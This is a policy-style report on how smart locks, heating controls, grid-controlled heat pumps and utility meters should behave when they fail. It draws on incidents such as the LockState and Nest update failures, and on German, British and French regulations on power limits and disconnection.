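On 7 August 2017 the American company LockState sent its 6000i locks an update meant for a different model. The update affected more than 500 customers, about 200 of them through Airbnb, the company told Threatpost (2017). It cut the locks off from LockState's servers, so the company could not fix them remotely. Owners had to return the lock for repair or ask for a new one.

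Accounts differ on what the locks did. Threatpost reports that they could no longer lock, while Graham Cluley's *Hundreds of ‘smart’ locks bricked by flubbed remote update* says that the door codes stopped working. Cluley explains that LockState stored the codes on its servers, so a lock without a connection could not accept one. If so, the keypad depended on a remote server even though it appeared to work locally.

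The metal key still worked after the update, but IBTimes UK's *Airbnb guests locked out as 'fatal' software update cripples hundreds* (2017) observes that this was little comfort to Airbnb customers who needed remote access. A guest who had not been given a key still could not get in.

In *Weekly Update 512*, the security writer Troy Hunt describes arriving home at 23:00 one night in 2026, after 33 hours of travelling from Paris, to find the batteries in his electronic lock dead. Holding a 9-volt battery to the terminals didn't work. Other doors had ordinary keys, but nobody had left one within reach, which Hunt puts down to complacency. A locksmith eventually opened an old mechanical lock on another door "in an alarmingly short time".

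The 9-volt method is a weak backup because it replaces only the battery and still relies on the lock's contacts, circuits and motor. A metal key bypasses all of these, although on some locks it still has to turn the same bolt.

The most dangerous of these failures locked people in. *I have a new smart home fear* (Android Authority, 2026) describes a failure at a rented property where its writer was staying. The lock's motor lost its grip on the deadbolt, and turning the catch on the inside did not move the bolt either. The owner took more than 24 hours to sort out the problem. The guests could get out because they were on the ground floor, but the article points out that the same fault in a high-rise flat would endanger lives.

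Nobody has counted how many people these failures stranded, and the reports come mostly from customers who complained. The reports show which ways of getting in failed together, but not how often smart locks fail or whether people with metal keys lock themselves out more often.

### Why building codes settle the way out

American building codes leave little choice about how a lock works for someone leaving. The International Building Code is a model that states and cities adopt as law. Its 2021 edition requires that people be able to open exit doors from the inside "without the use of a key or special knowledge or effort" (reproduced in iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Key Operated Locks*, 2021). With some exceptions, a single movement must release every latch and lock on the door.

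The model code for houses similarly requires every home to have at least one hinged exit door that opens from inside without a key, according to the Building Code Forum, which quotes the rule. Jaspector says a deadbolt complies if it has a thumb turn on the inside, but not if it needs a key on both sides. A lock that required an app or a code to leave would presumably not comply either, since a code is special knowledge. A thumb turn that mechanically moves the bolt satisfies the rule whether or not the lock has power.

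These rules can be so firm because someone trapped in a fire may have minutes to live, while letting people out of their own homes barely reduces security. If a false denial does 1,000 units of harm and a false grant does 1, the break-even formula gives a threshold of about 0.001, so the door should open for practically everyone. The building code exempts places of detention from the single-movement rule because letting the wrong person out of them can do real harm.

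A lock can comply when it is installed and break later, as the jammed deadbolt did. Chicago's municipal code partly deals with this by allowing a lock on an exit door if the hardware is of an approved type, but only while it "is in working condition".

None of these provisions helps a resident get in. They largely leave it to the owner to decide how a home's door locks from the outside, and the owner may choose a lock that stays locked in every kind of failure.

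### Tenants who cannot choose the lock

In a rented home, the owner chooses how the lock fails, but the tenant is the one who gets locked out. Matt Brown, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, lived in an apartment building whose managers installed smart locks from Chirp Systems and told everyone to use its app. Brown told Krebs on Security (2024) that residents had no alternative: "It's either agree to use the app or move." After he complained, the leasing office sold him a backup key fob for $50.

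Whoever manages a smart lock can usually withdraw access. The Nest × Yale Lock lets its owner restrict a person's code to certain hours, and a person who tries the code at other times gets a message to try again later. A landlord with the same kind of control could cancel a tenant's code from an office, in a dispute or by clerical mistake. To shut out a tenant who has a metal key, the landlord would have to send someone to change the lock.

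If the landlord cancels a code by mistake, the tenant can be locked out without warning, whichever way the lock is set to fail. A metal key lets the tenant in both then and when the batteries die.

Remote cancellation is also useful when a former tenant or a violent ex-partner should lose access promptly, since either could keep using a metal key. But changing the mechanical lock would fix that at modest expense, and a wrongful lockout on a winter night is much harder to put right. The exit rules guarantee only a way out, so they don't entitle a tenant to a key. Whether a landlord must provide one depends on local housing law and the lease.

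### Security flaws that no default can stop

Brown also found passwords stored in the Chirp app and reported this to the company in March 2021. Three years later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that attackers could exploit the weakness remotely, and rated its severity 9.1 out of 10. Krebs on Security reported that the locks secured an estimated 50,000 homes.

The agency then withdrew the most alarming part. NIST's *CVE-2024-2197 Detail* (2024), the corrected official record, rates the severity at 2.3. It says an attacker within Bluetooth range could interfere with a beacon that tells the app when a user is near a door, but could not change the locks' settings. Chirp Systems' *Updated Statement on CISA Advisory ICSA-24-067-01* likewise says nothing in the company's code would let an attacker take control of a door. Brown had described a more serious problem,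 but August, the company whose technology operated the locks, said its own investigation found no evidence for it.

The case still shows what a serious flaw of this kind could do. An intruder with a working stolen password could open a lock that fails closed as easily as one that fails open, because the lock would be working normally when it accepted the password. Such a flaw could also expose thousands of doors at once, whereas a copied metal key usually opens one.

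Backup routes have weaknesses too. Brown warned that someone near a resident could copy the fob, and Hunt's locksmith opened the old lock very quickly. But both attacks require someone to come to the building, so neither works on a whole city from a distance.

### What combination the cases support

The inside handle or thumb turn should move the bolt mechanically, so that people can leave whether or not the motor, batteries and software are working. The jammed deadbolt is the clearest example of why this is needed, and building codes already support it.

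Entry is less clear-cut. With the earlier figures for a front door (100 units of harm for a lockout, 50 for a break-in, and residents making up 99 of every 100 people who try the door), the door should unlock in a power cut. But those figures assume that a locked-out resident has no other way in. Suppose the resident carries a key, which reduces the harm of a lockout to a quarter of a unit, for a few seconds' nuisance. The share of residents needed to justify unlocking then rises from 0.33 to 0.995, which is above 0.99, so the door should stay locked.

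This holds only if the resident almost always has the key. If residents leave it behind one time in ten, the average harm of a locked door is about 10 units, the threshold drops to 0.83, and unlocking is better again. On these figures, staying locked is better only if a resident has no backup less than about once in 390 attempts. Two backups that are each missing one time in twenty would just meet this limit if they fail independently, since both would be missing one time in 400.

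In practice, the different ways of opening a lock often fail together. Hunt's 9-volt battery relied on the same lock as the dead batteries, and LockState's door codes relied on the same connection as its remote control. People who have used an app without trouble for a year also stop carrying any other way to get in, so they have no backup if the app fails.

The cases therefore support a private front door that stays locked when its electronics fail, with at least two other ways in that depend on as few of the same things as possible. One should be a metal key, with a spare kept outside the home, perhaps with a neighbour. The other could be a keypad that checks codes stored in the lock itself, including codes for carers and guests. Bluetooth is a useful third route, but it stops working if the phone or the lock's batteries fail. Remote unlocking is best treated as a convenience, since it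 has failed for nearly two days at a time. Product standards can require some of these features. An outage drill would reveal a missing key while somebody is still at home to open the door.

A lock that fails closed is much harder to justify if the owner will not provide a mechanical backup. This matters most in rented homes, where the landlord chooses the lock and the tenant gets locked out if it fails. A landlord who installs a smart lock should give the tenant a free metal key at the start of the tenancy.

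The shared entrance to a block of flats is different because each flat has its own locked door. If the entrance fails open, a burglar can get into the hallway, but residents can still reach their front doors. If it fails closed, one fault can lock out every resident. A magnetic lock that releases in a power cut is therefore a reasonable choice for the entrance, as long as the flat doors stay locked and residents can open them without power.

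## What should heating do when its remote control fails?

Unlike a front door, a heating system can run at half power or keep a house cooler than usual. It also has several layers of control, each of which can fail separately. The burner or heat pump has safety devices that can stop it. A thermostat compares the room with a chosen temperature and switches the heat on and off. In many homes, someone outside, such as the thermostat's maker, a landlord or the local electricity grid operator, can now change that temperature or cap the power.

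### Why the burner should fail closed and the outer layers should not

A gas boiler has a sensor in or beside the flame. While the sensor detects a flame, an electric current holds the gas valve open against a spring. If the flame goes out, the current stops and the spring closes the valve. The boiler usually tries to relight a few times, then locks out until somebody resets it. A power cut or a broken wire also stops the current, so the valve fails closed in nearly every kind of fault.

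A gas valve that stayed open after the flame went out would not keep the house warm, and the unburned gas could explode. The flame sensor can also fail while the burner is working normally, in which case closing the valve does cut off heat. The valve should still close, because the boiler cannot distinguish a failed sensor from a flame that has gone out, and a cooling house leaves time to call an engineer. Heat pumps have no flame, but they have similar cut-outs, such as a switch that stops the compressor when the pressure gets too high.

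Engineers connect these devices in series, so that any one of them can stop the burner. This improves safety, but each extra device can also leave the house cold. If the remote control is part of the same series, a server failure can stop a working boiler.

An installer can instead connect two thermostats in parallel, so that either can call for heat, while the safety cut-outs can still stop the burner. Suppose an internet thermostat and a simple mechanical one each fail to call for heat 1% of the time, independently. In series, the boiler would miss a call about 2% of the time. In parallel, with the mechanical thermostat set to 12°C, the house would lose this minimum heating only 0.01% of the time. However, a thermostat stuck on "heat" can overheat the rooms, which mostly wastes fuel.

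When an outer layer fails, control should therefore pass to the next layer in. A thermostat that loses its server should follow its own schedule, and a boiler that loses its thermostat should have a basic backup. Holding the last state is not always good enough. Suppose a family turns the heating down to 8°C through an app before a holiday and comes home in a cold spell while the server is down. A thermostat that holds its last state will keep the house at 8°C unless a dial on the wall can override the app.

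Many heating systems already have a minimum temperature, called frost protection. A sensor turns the heat on at a few degrees above freezing, typically about 5°C, even if the schedule and the app have turned it off. This needs only local power and fuel, but it is designed to protect the pipes. The house in RMI's model that fell to 4°C after eight hours was already dangerous for the people in it, so a minimum that protects residents has to be much higher. The part of the system that enforces it also has to keep working during the fault.

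### The thermostat that switched itself off

In December 2015 the internet thermostat maker Nest sent out a software update that drained its thermostats' batteries. According to 9to5Google's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* (2016), the fault affected all three generations of the device, and most users noticed nothing for two weeks. Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016) reports that Nest co-founder Matt Rogers confirmed the cause.

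In *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, carried by NDTV, Nick Bilton of the New York Times describes a crying baby waking the household at 4 a.m. He had set his Nest thermostat to 70°F (21°C) for the night, but it was off and the baby's room was at 64°F (18°C). The heating had failed closed, because a thermostat without power cannot signal a boiler to turn on, even if the boiler works.

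The heat came back when owners repaired the thermostats by hand. Nest's nine-step procedure included taking the device off the wall and connecting it to a computer. The company said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of users. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many people lost their heat. Bilton wrote of "an untold number of customers", while Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, called them "a select few".

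Fine Homebuilding (2016) passed on a warning that pipes could freeze and burst in second homes. Nobody would be there to carry out the nine steps, and a frost setting inside the failed thermostat would have done nothing. A frost sensor in the boiler, with its own power supply, would have kept working. The two-week delay also means that a one-week trial of the update on a few homes would probably have missed the fault.

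### A lock that worked as intended

On 30 August 2022, the Colorado utility Xcel Energy took control of thousands of working thermostats. The customers had joined a scheme that let Xcel adjust their air conditioning on hot days. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) explains that they received a $100 credit and $25 a year, and could normally override the company's setting, but not in a declared energy emergency. A utility could limit electric heating in winter in the same way.

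Xcel confirmed to Denver7 that 22,000 customers were locked out of their thermostats for hours when it was about 90°F (32°C) outside. WPXI gives 22,000 as the scheme's entire membership, so the number locked out may have been lower. One customer found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, and some people reported 88°F (31°C) indoors. Customers could not restore their cooling settings until Xcel ended the lock, which was the first in the scheme's six years.

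The lock reduced the cooling without turning it off, so customers still had some. But if the reports of 88°F are right, a thermostat setting does not guarantee a temperature. The customers had agreed to the scheme, which makes the lock easier to defend than one a landlord imposes. Still, someone who signed up for $25 a year may not have been thinking about being ill in a heatwave. Xcel could have kept the override and made anyone who used it give up the year's payment, or it could have asked people to use less electricity. Utilities sometimes do this through emergency alerts, and a brief from the Colorado General Assembly mentions one that Xcel issued in August 2025.

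This kind of lock needs an end time stored in the thermostat. Otherwise, if the internet connection fails after the thermostat receives the lock, the message that releases it may never arrive.

### Attacks that stopped the heat

In autumn 2016, a flood of internet traffic disabled the computers that ran the heating and hot water in at least two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland. Metropolitan.fi reports that the controllers responded by restarting repeatedly, so the heating never came on. Simo Rounela, head of the buildings' management company, estimated that the attack lasted from late October to 3 November. Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) dates the loss of heat to 3 and 4 November. The company restored the heat by switching the systems to manual and moving them behind firewalls.

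Restarting turned a network problem into a loss of heat here, though it is a sensible response to a single fault. A controller that has restarted three times in ten minutes could disconnect from the network and run on its local settings, since heating a building doesn't require the internet. Residents would lose only the option of having their heating adjusted remotely.

Falling back to local control would not have been enough in the Ukrainian city of Lviv. In January 2024, malware called FrostyGoop attacked a district heating company that serves 600 apartment buildings, and many of them lost heat, according to SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City's Residents Without Heating*. Dragos, the security firm that described the malware, said the attackers made controllers report false measurements, which caused the system to operate incorrectly. Engineers needed almost two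 days to fix it.

The failure was silent because the controllers were still running and receiving readings, so nothing triggered a fallback state. To notice the problem, the heating company would have needed a second measurement that the attackers could not alter, such as one from a separate thermometer on the pipe into each building. An operator who saw that the two readings differed could then have run the pumps by hand.

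Poland's heating stayed on during a larger attack on 29 December 2025. Attackers struck wind and solar farms and a combined heat and power plant, which produces both heat and electricity. That plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team. A second plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to failing.

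CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that at about 7 a.m. the attacker put industrial controllers at the smaller plant into "stop" mode and set a password that prevented the staff from restarting them. The plant's steam turbine and water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30 the staff began resetting the controllers to their factory settings and loading backup copies of their programs. The attacker remained in the network until about 10:10. The plant had only a short outage, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

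Maintenance was under way that day, and the plant's managers at first blamed a contractor's mistake. They could recover without knowing the real cause because the staff were on site and had the backups. Resetting the controllers erased their logs, which made the later investigation harder, but it was surely the right choice in December. Manual control also restored the heat in Lappeenranta. A manual mode works as an override only if somebody nearby knows how to use it, and a block of flats may have nobody who does at night.

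### How Germany limits heat pumps without cutting them off

Grid operators have a legitimate reason to turn heating down, because local cables or the transformer can overload if every heat pump and car charger in a street runs at once. Section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act lets the grid operator limit these devices, and the detailed rules guarantee each one a minimum amount of power.

The Bundesnetzagentur's *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen* (2023), a ruling by Germany's federal network regulator, took effect on 1 January 2024. It covers heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioning and batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kilowatts (kW) and started operating after 2023. The grid operator may limit the power they draw only when objectively necessary to prevent or end a danger to the grid, and only for as long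 as the danger lasts.

A device that the grid operator controls directly keeps at least 4.2 kW. For a heat pump rated above 11 kW, the minimum is normally 0.4 times its rating, so a 20 kW unit keeps 8 kW. A household can also have an energy management system, which divides one allowance among several devices. With a heat pump rated at 11 kW or less and a car charger, the household then gets 4.2 + 0.8 × 4.2, or about 7.6 kW. It may use as much of that as it likes for the heat pump and charge the car later.

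This floor does not guarantee that a heat pump can keep running. If a device cannot run at the limit, the ruling requires it to drop to the next lower level at which it can run. A heat pump that draws 6 kW when it is on and has no lower setting would have to switch off, even though its owner is entitled to 4.2 kW. The ruling exempts chargers for emergency services and heat pumps that serve critical infrastructure, but not heat pumps in the homes of frail people.

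The final ruling also sets no daily time limit on ordinary reductions. A paper written for the consumer federation vzbv (2022) had criticised the draft rules for this omission. The ruling's limit of two hours a day applies only to "preventive" control, a temporary method for grid operators that cannot yet measure the load on their local networks.

### What happens when the signal stops

The grid operator sends its limits to a control box in the building, which passes them to the heat pump. VDE FNN's *Requirements for the technical design of the physical and logical interfaces* (2024), a guideline from the technical forum for German electricity networks, describes the connection between the box and the heat pump. EEBUS, an open communication standard, is one of the languages the two devices can use. The sequence below assumes a heat pump with a fallback limit of 4.2 kW.

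1. While the connection works, the control box sends the heat pump a fallback limit and the length of time for which it applies. The documentation of an open-source EEBUS program on pkg.go.dev gives the limit in watts and allows a duration of between 2 and 24 hours.
2. The control box also sends a regular "heartbeat", a short message which shows that the connection is still alive.
3. If the grid operator's measurements show an overload, it must order a reduction without delay, which normally means within five minutes. The control box passes on the limit, and the heat pump confirms that it has complied.
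4. When the danger is over, the grid operator lifts the limits in stages, so that the devices do not overload the grid again.
5. If the heartbeat stops, the heat pump enters its "failsafe" state and obeys the fallback limit of 4.2 kW. The control box records the fault and tries to reconnect.
6. If the connection returns in time, the control box takes over again. If it does not, the heat pump no longer has to obey the limit once the set duration has passed.
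7. If the fault is on the customer's side, the customer must repair it immediately or keep the device at the minimum power permanently.

The fallback limit also applies when the device starts up, according to the pkg.go.dev documentation for another part of the program. This helps after a power cut, when every heat pump in the street restarts in a cold house and would otherwise draw full power.

In this report's terms, the heat pump falls back to a floor and later fails open. Its owner can follow this on a screen. *Smart Grid power limitation*, KOSTAL's manual for an energy meter, describes one that shows the time since the last heartbeat, and the limit and duration that apply if the connection is lost.

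In older equipment, where the control box uses a relay (a simple electrical switch), the heat pump is limited only while the relay is active. If the control box loses power, the relay releases and the heat pump immediately returns to full power. The same legal rule produces two different defaults, depending on the wiring. Newer homes will mostly have the slower release, because connection rules make the digital interface mandatory for new installations (VDE FNN, 2026).

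The heartbeat covers only the few metres between the control box and the heat pump. The control box can store the grid operator's commands and carry them out without a connection to the operator. If that connection fails during a reduction, the heartbeat continues and the fallback never starts. The end time stored with the command then determines when the household gets full power back, as it would with a locked thermostat.

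### Should the limit survive an outage?

Suppose a street has 60 homes, each with a heat pump that draws 6 kW on a very cold evening. Everything else in the street uses 100 kW, and the transformer can carry 400 kW. With every heat pump at full power, the total is 460 kW, which overloads the transformer. Limiting each heat pump to 4.2 kW brings the total down to 352 kW. If a communication failure lifted that limit on all the heat pumps at once, the transformer could trip and leave all 60 homes without heat. So failing open immediately could be the worst default for the street, even though it looks kindest to each household.

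Keeping the limit in force during an outage also removes a household's reason to cause one. Pulling out the cable gains the household nothing at first or, because of the seventh step, later. If the fault is on the grid operator's side, the limit expires and the operator bears the risk of an overload, which gives it a good reason to make repairs quickly. These rules deter abuse better than cutting anyone off would. They are less fair to a tenant whose landlord is slow to replace a broken router, although the tenant still keeps the minimum.

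Whether the minimum is enough depends on the house. Take a poorly insulated one at 20°C that loses 15 kW of heat when it is −10°C outside, and a heat pump that delivers 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. At 4.2 kW it supplies 10.5 kW of heat, which would eventually let the house settle at 11°C. With no heat at all, the house would fall towards −10°C. If the house has cooled about 63% of the way to its final temperature after 20 hours, the indoor temperature after *t* hours is

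*T* = *F* + (20 − *F*) × e^(−*t*/20)

where *F* is the final temperature. The results, ignoring heat from people, appliances and the sun, are as follows.

| Heat pump | After 2 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full power | 20°C | 20°C |
| Limited to 4.2 kW | 19.1°C | 13.7°C |
| Switched off because it cannot run at 4.2 kW | 17.1°C | −1.0°C |

A two-hour fallback is tolerable in all three cases. A 24-hour fallback leaves the house unpleasantly cold at 4.2 kW and freezes it if the heat pump has no lower setting. Protecting the grid does not require letting a house freeze. With the other homes at 4.2 kW, the transformer has 48 kW to spare, and each home that returns to full power uses only 1.8 kW more, so there is room for 26 of the 60 homes to return.

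That spare capacity could allow a better rule than a clock alone. Each heat pump could keep to the fallback limit until its own thermometer fell to, say, 16°C, and then return to full power. Well-insulated homes would rarely get that cold during an evening peak, leaving the spare capacity for the homes that cool quickest. A heat pump that can only be on or off could be exempt from the limit, as long as the grid operator had counted it at full power. If more than 26 homes got that cold at once, the street would run short of capacity, and someone would have to decide which homes would get full power first.

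The minimum should also be built into the heat pump. The regulator's ruling binds the grid operator, but it doesn't stop a faulty or hacked control box from sending a limit of zero. A heat pump that rejected any limit below its guaranteed minimum would still keep the house warm, without outside help.

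## How should systems that cut off electricity, gas or water fail?

A heat pump with a guaranteed minimum still stops if the meter disconnects the house. Many smart electricity meters contain a switch that the supplier can open remotely, and British smart gas meters contain a valve that the supplier can close. Unlike the failure of a lock or a boiler, these disconnections are usually deliberate responses to an unpaid bill, so the most serious errors can happen while the equipment is working properly.

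Without a remote switch, the company has to send someone to disconnect a home. That person may find a freezing house or a customer on an oxygen machine, and can leave the supply on. A smart meter tracks the time and the account balance, but it doesn't measure illness or age. If the rules protect sick customers who owe money from disconnection, cutting one off remotely is a failure that the system doesn't detect.

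The cost of the visit also protected people with small debts. If sending a van costs $60, a company loses money by disconnecting someone over a $50 debt, even if the customer then pays in full. A remote command costs almost nothing, so disconnecting that customer becomes worthwhile.

### How often do companies cut people off?

American companies disconnected homes' electricity for unpaid bills 13.4 million times in 2024 and reconnected it 11.4 million times, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* (2026). They had 143.0 million customers and sent 94.9 million final notices. Gas companies disconnected customers another 1.7 million times. The Energy and Policy Institute gives slightly different totals of 13.5 million for electricity and 1.6 million for gas.

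These figures count events, so a household that loses its power three times in a year counts three times. A rate of 9.4 disconnections per 100 customers therefore doesn't mean that 9.4% of customers lost power. The gap between disconnections and reconnections also doesn't mean that 2 million homes were left without power, since some customers had moved out and others got their power back the following year.

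EIA did not collect the length of each disconnection, so an hour without power counts the same as a week, and the harm is very hard to estimate. The national associations of state regulators and consumer advocates had asked EIA to collect the lengths, along with data on payment plans and written-off debts, but the Regulatory Assistance Project reports that EIA adopted none of their suggestions.

An unpaid bill can also keep people from getting their next home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a couple in temporary state-supported housing who owe $1,035 for electricity. Many listings they see require new tenants to have no unpaid electric bills.

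American electricity companies made one disconnection for every seven final notices, while gas companies, which generally have to send someone, made about one for every sixteen. Electricity companies' remote switches may explain part of this gap, but winter protections and the size of the bills also differ between the two fuels. Public Service Company of Oklahoma reported 58 electricity disconnections per 100 customers in 2024, the highest rate among investor-owned utilities, according to the Energy and Policy Institute. Disconnecting the same accounts repeatedly would produce a rate like that, and a remote switch makes doing so cheap, but the figure alone doesn't show that this happened.

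No study seems to isolate the effect of the switch. A good one would compare districts served by the same company that got remote meters at different times, and would count disconnections, the people affected and the hours they went without service.

### What a British prepayment meter does as credit runs out

A prepayment meter disconnects people without anyone deciding to do it. Version 3.1 of *SEC Schedule 9*, the technical specification for British smart meters, sets out the disconnection sequence. The supplier chooses the amounts and the hours.

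Suppose a household has £2 of electricity credit at 6 p.m. on a winter Friday. It spends 25p an hour, including fixed charges, and can borrow £10 of emergency credit. Its supplier lets the meter cut off the power only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on weekdays, and only when the balance is below zero.

1. The meter subtracts the cost of the electricity, the standing charge and any debt instalments from the balance. When credit gets low, it shows a warning and sends an alert over the home's radio network.
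2. It offers the emergency credit, which someone in the household has to activate. The original £2 runs out at 2 a.m. on Saturday, and the emergency credit lasts until 6 p.m. on Sunday.
3. The meter's "non-disablement calendar" lists the periods when it must not cut off the supply for lack of credit. Sunday evening is one of them, so the power stays on and the balance falls below zero.
4. At 10 a.m. on Monday the protected period ends and the meter opens its switch. The household now owes £4 on top of the £10 it borrowed.
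5. When someone tops up, the meter takes a share for older debts, then repays the emergency credit, and adds only the remainder to the balance. If the share is 20%, the household needs to pay just over £17.50 to bring the balance above zero. A £10 payment would disappear into the debts and leave the power off.
6. Once the balance is high enough, the meter "arms" the supply, which allows the customer to switch it back on.

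Protected hours let people run out of credit at night or at the weekend, when shops and help lines may be closed, without losing their supply. But the protection doesn't restore a supply that is already off, so a household that loses power at 3:30 p.m. on Friday, half an hour before protected hours begin, gets no help from them that weekend.

Getting the power back also costs more the longer it is off. The standing charge continues after the cut-off, and so can the debt instalments if the supplier has left that setting on. At 60p a day, ten days without power add £6 to the debt, which raises the necessary payment by £7.50. Charges can build up in the same way when a customer does not add credit every week, according to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG). The industry calls the resulting loss of supply "self-disconnection", even when the customer has simply run out of money.

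Smart Energy Code Company's *MP244 ‘Device Alerts for Smart Meter credit replenishment’* reproduces a newer version of the rules, which keeps the same basic sequence. It also proposes a new alert for when a customer who has topped up turns the supply back on. This would help suppliers find customers who have paid but can't reach the meter or don't realise there is a button to press.

### What if the customer cannot pay because the system is down?

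Normally, a customer pays through an app or a shop and the credit travels over the network to the meter. The specification also provides a backup code that the customer can type into the meter. The meter itself checks that the code is genuine, unused and meant for that meter, so the code works without a network.

| What is down | Credit sent over the network | Typed code | Emergency credit |
|---|---|---|---|
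| Network outside the home | No | Yes | Yes |
| Radio link inside the home | No | Yes, at the meter | Yes, at the meter |
| Payment service | No | Only a code bought earlier | Yes |

The specification requires prepayment to continue when the meter loses its link to the home network, so the balance keeps falling even when a fault prevents payments from getting through. If the payment service in the example had failed at 6 p.m. on Friday, the household would have lost its power 64 hours later, even if it had kept trying to pay. A household that ran low on credit on a Tuesday morning would have had much less time.

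The meter fails by cutting off supply after a delay. It cannot distinguish a customer who has not paid from one whose payment the system could not accept. The supplier can make that distinction during a payment outage, and if the network still works, the supplier can send every affected meter some credit or extend the protected hours.

If the network is down as well, only the meter can prevent the cut-off. A better default would be to suspend cut-offs for up to a week when a meter has received no signal from its supplier for a day, while still recording the debt. Customers who blocked the signal deliberately would still owe for that week's electricity. The specification's prepayment rules contain no such suspension.

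A typed code is a poor backup for someone who cannot use it. Ofgem (2023), the British energy regulator, tells suppliers to consider whether a customer can understand and operate a prepayment meter. It also tells them to consider the distance to the nearest shop that sells credit, because a smart meter's remote functions may fail and leave the customer to top up by hand.

### Why gas must wait for someone at the meter

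If the gas goes off while someone is cooking, the flame goes out but the tap on the hob may stay open. An older hob has no flame sensor to shut off the gas. If the supply then comes back while everyone is asleep, the kitchen fills with unburned gas. Restoring electricity is less dangerous, though it can start a fire if a cooker was left on.

The specification therefore lets a supplier switch electricity on remotely but only arm a gas meter, and someone then has to turn on the gas at the meter itself. The meter then measures the flow. If gas is passing faster than a set rate, which suggests an open tap, the meter closes the valve again and sounds an alarm. A small leak could stay below that rate, so the person still needs to check the appliances.

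A gas supply that is on should therefore usually stay on when the network fails, because the household is heating and cooking safely. Once it is off, it should stay off until someone is present. This makes a mistaken cut-off very hard to reverse. If a faulty program closes 10,000 gas valves, a second command can't reopen them, and a customer who can't get out of bed needs a visit. A supplier should limit how many valves its systems can close in an hour, so that staff notice such a mistake while it affects few homes.

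The specification also lets the supplier choose whether the gas valve locks shut or stays as it was when the meter loses battery power. Locking it prevents the customer from using unmetered gas but can leave a paying household without heat until an engineer arrives. Leaving it as it was means the supplier loses some gas. The meter sends an alert when the battery falls below 10% of its capacity, which should leave time to replace it. In winter, leaving the valve as it was is the better setting, because a cold house is worse than some unmetered gas.

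Since 1999, the law in England and Wales has barred water companies from disconnecting a home for an unpaid bill or restricting its flow with a limiting device. The companies have to recover the debt in other ways, like most businesses that have already delivered what they sold.

### Moving customers to prepayment from an office

A British supplier can also switch an ordinary smart meter to prepayment with a remote command. The household keeps its supply at first, but from then on the meter will disconnect it whenever the credit runs out. If the balance starts at zero, that could happen almost immediately.

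Under rules that came into force in November 2023, a supplier must make at least ten attempts to contact a customer and carry out a welfare visit before moving them to prepayment without consent. It must also provide £30 of starting credit per meter, and it must not move some groups at all, such as people who depend on powered medical equipment. The visit partly restores a check that remote switching removed, because somebody sees the home before prepayment begins.

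The British Gas case shows what can happen when these checks are weak. Ofgem's *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026) covers five years of remote switching to prepayment and of prepayment meters fitted under court warrants. Auditors examined a random sample of 383 of the 202,617 cases. In 40 (10.4%), a customer had a prepayment meter when it was not safe and reasonably practicable. Ofgem considers it reasonable to extend the results to all the cases, which would mean about 21,000 customers, or roughly 15,000 to 27,000 allowing for sampling error.

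In 23 sampled cases, the company proceeded with a warrant without an adequate risk assessment, even though the account had risk markers. An external review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021 had flagged some of the failings, but Ofgem found that the company took sufficient action only after the investigation began.

British Gas also made poor use of the data available from its smart meters. It monitored self-disconnection the same way for smart and traditional meters, although smart meters provide more detailed data. It left out some customers, including those who had recently been in contact, and contacted nobody more than four times a year, so a customer whose power went off every week could reach that limit in a month.

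The remaining safeguard was extra credit for vulnerable customers, which works as an override. British Gas set default limits on how much a customer could have and how often, and staff enforced them with unclear guidance on when to make exceptions. An override with a fixed quota fails closed for the people who need it most often. In 2023 the company also began asking customers who already owed for extra credit to share their bank data before they could get more, and normally declined those who refused. Ofgem found that this broke the rules too.

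Ofgem closed the British Gas case through what it calls "alternative action", without a formal penalty, though newspapers and campaigners called the outcome a fine. According to the End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *British Gas fined £20m over forced prepayment meter scandal*, the company agreed to pay £20 million into a redress fund and write off up to £70 million of vulnerable customers' energy debt. Ofgem chief executive Tim Jarvis said that fitting prepayment meters under warrant should "only be a last resort".

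A month later Ofgem settled with another supplier, OVO, over inadequate monitoring of prepayment customers. OVO agreed to pay £7 million in redress and provide £3.4 million in credit and debt relief, according to the End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *OVO Energy fined as prepayment meter scandal continues to expose failures*. Two large suppliers had installed prepayment meters that cut people off automatically, then failed to properly monitor who was losing supply.

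### Cutting the power down instead of off

A limiter lets a household use a small amount of electricity and cuts the supply if the household uses more. It can provide a basic supply, much like the minimum power for German heat pumps, but only if the household can live within the limit and easily restore power after a cutoff.

France relies heavily on limiters. Énergie-Info (2023), the French energy ombudsman's information service, describes a decree that requires suppliers to limit certain households' electricity for 60 days before cutting it off. The decree covers households that receive state help with energy or housing costs and have a smart meter. The supplier must send two letters before reducing their supply to 1 kVA, or roughly 1,000 watts. EDF, the country's largest supplier, has used this limit instead of cut-offs since April 2022, according to Service-Public.fr, the government's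 information site. No supplier in France may cut off electricity or gas between 1 November and 31 March.

The figures suggest that limiters have replaced some cut-offs. The Médiateur national de l'énergie (2024), the energy ombudsman, counted 735,596 power limitations, up 15% on 2022, and 265,312 electricity and gas cut-offs, down 18%. By these percentages, companies made about 96,000 more limitations and 58,000 fewer cut-offs. The total therefore rose by about 4%, although some households probably appear in both counts. Companies may find it easier to use a gentler measure on more people.

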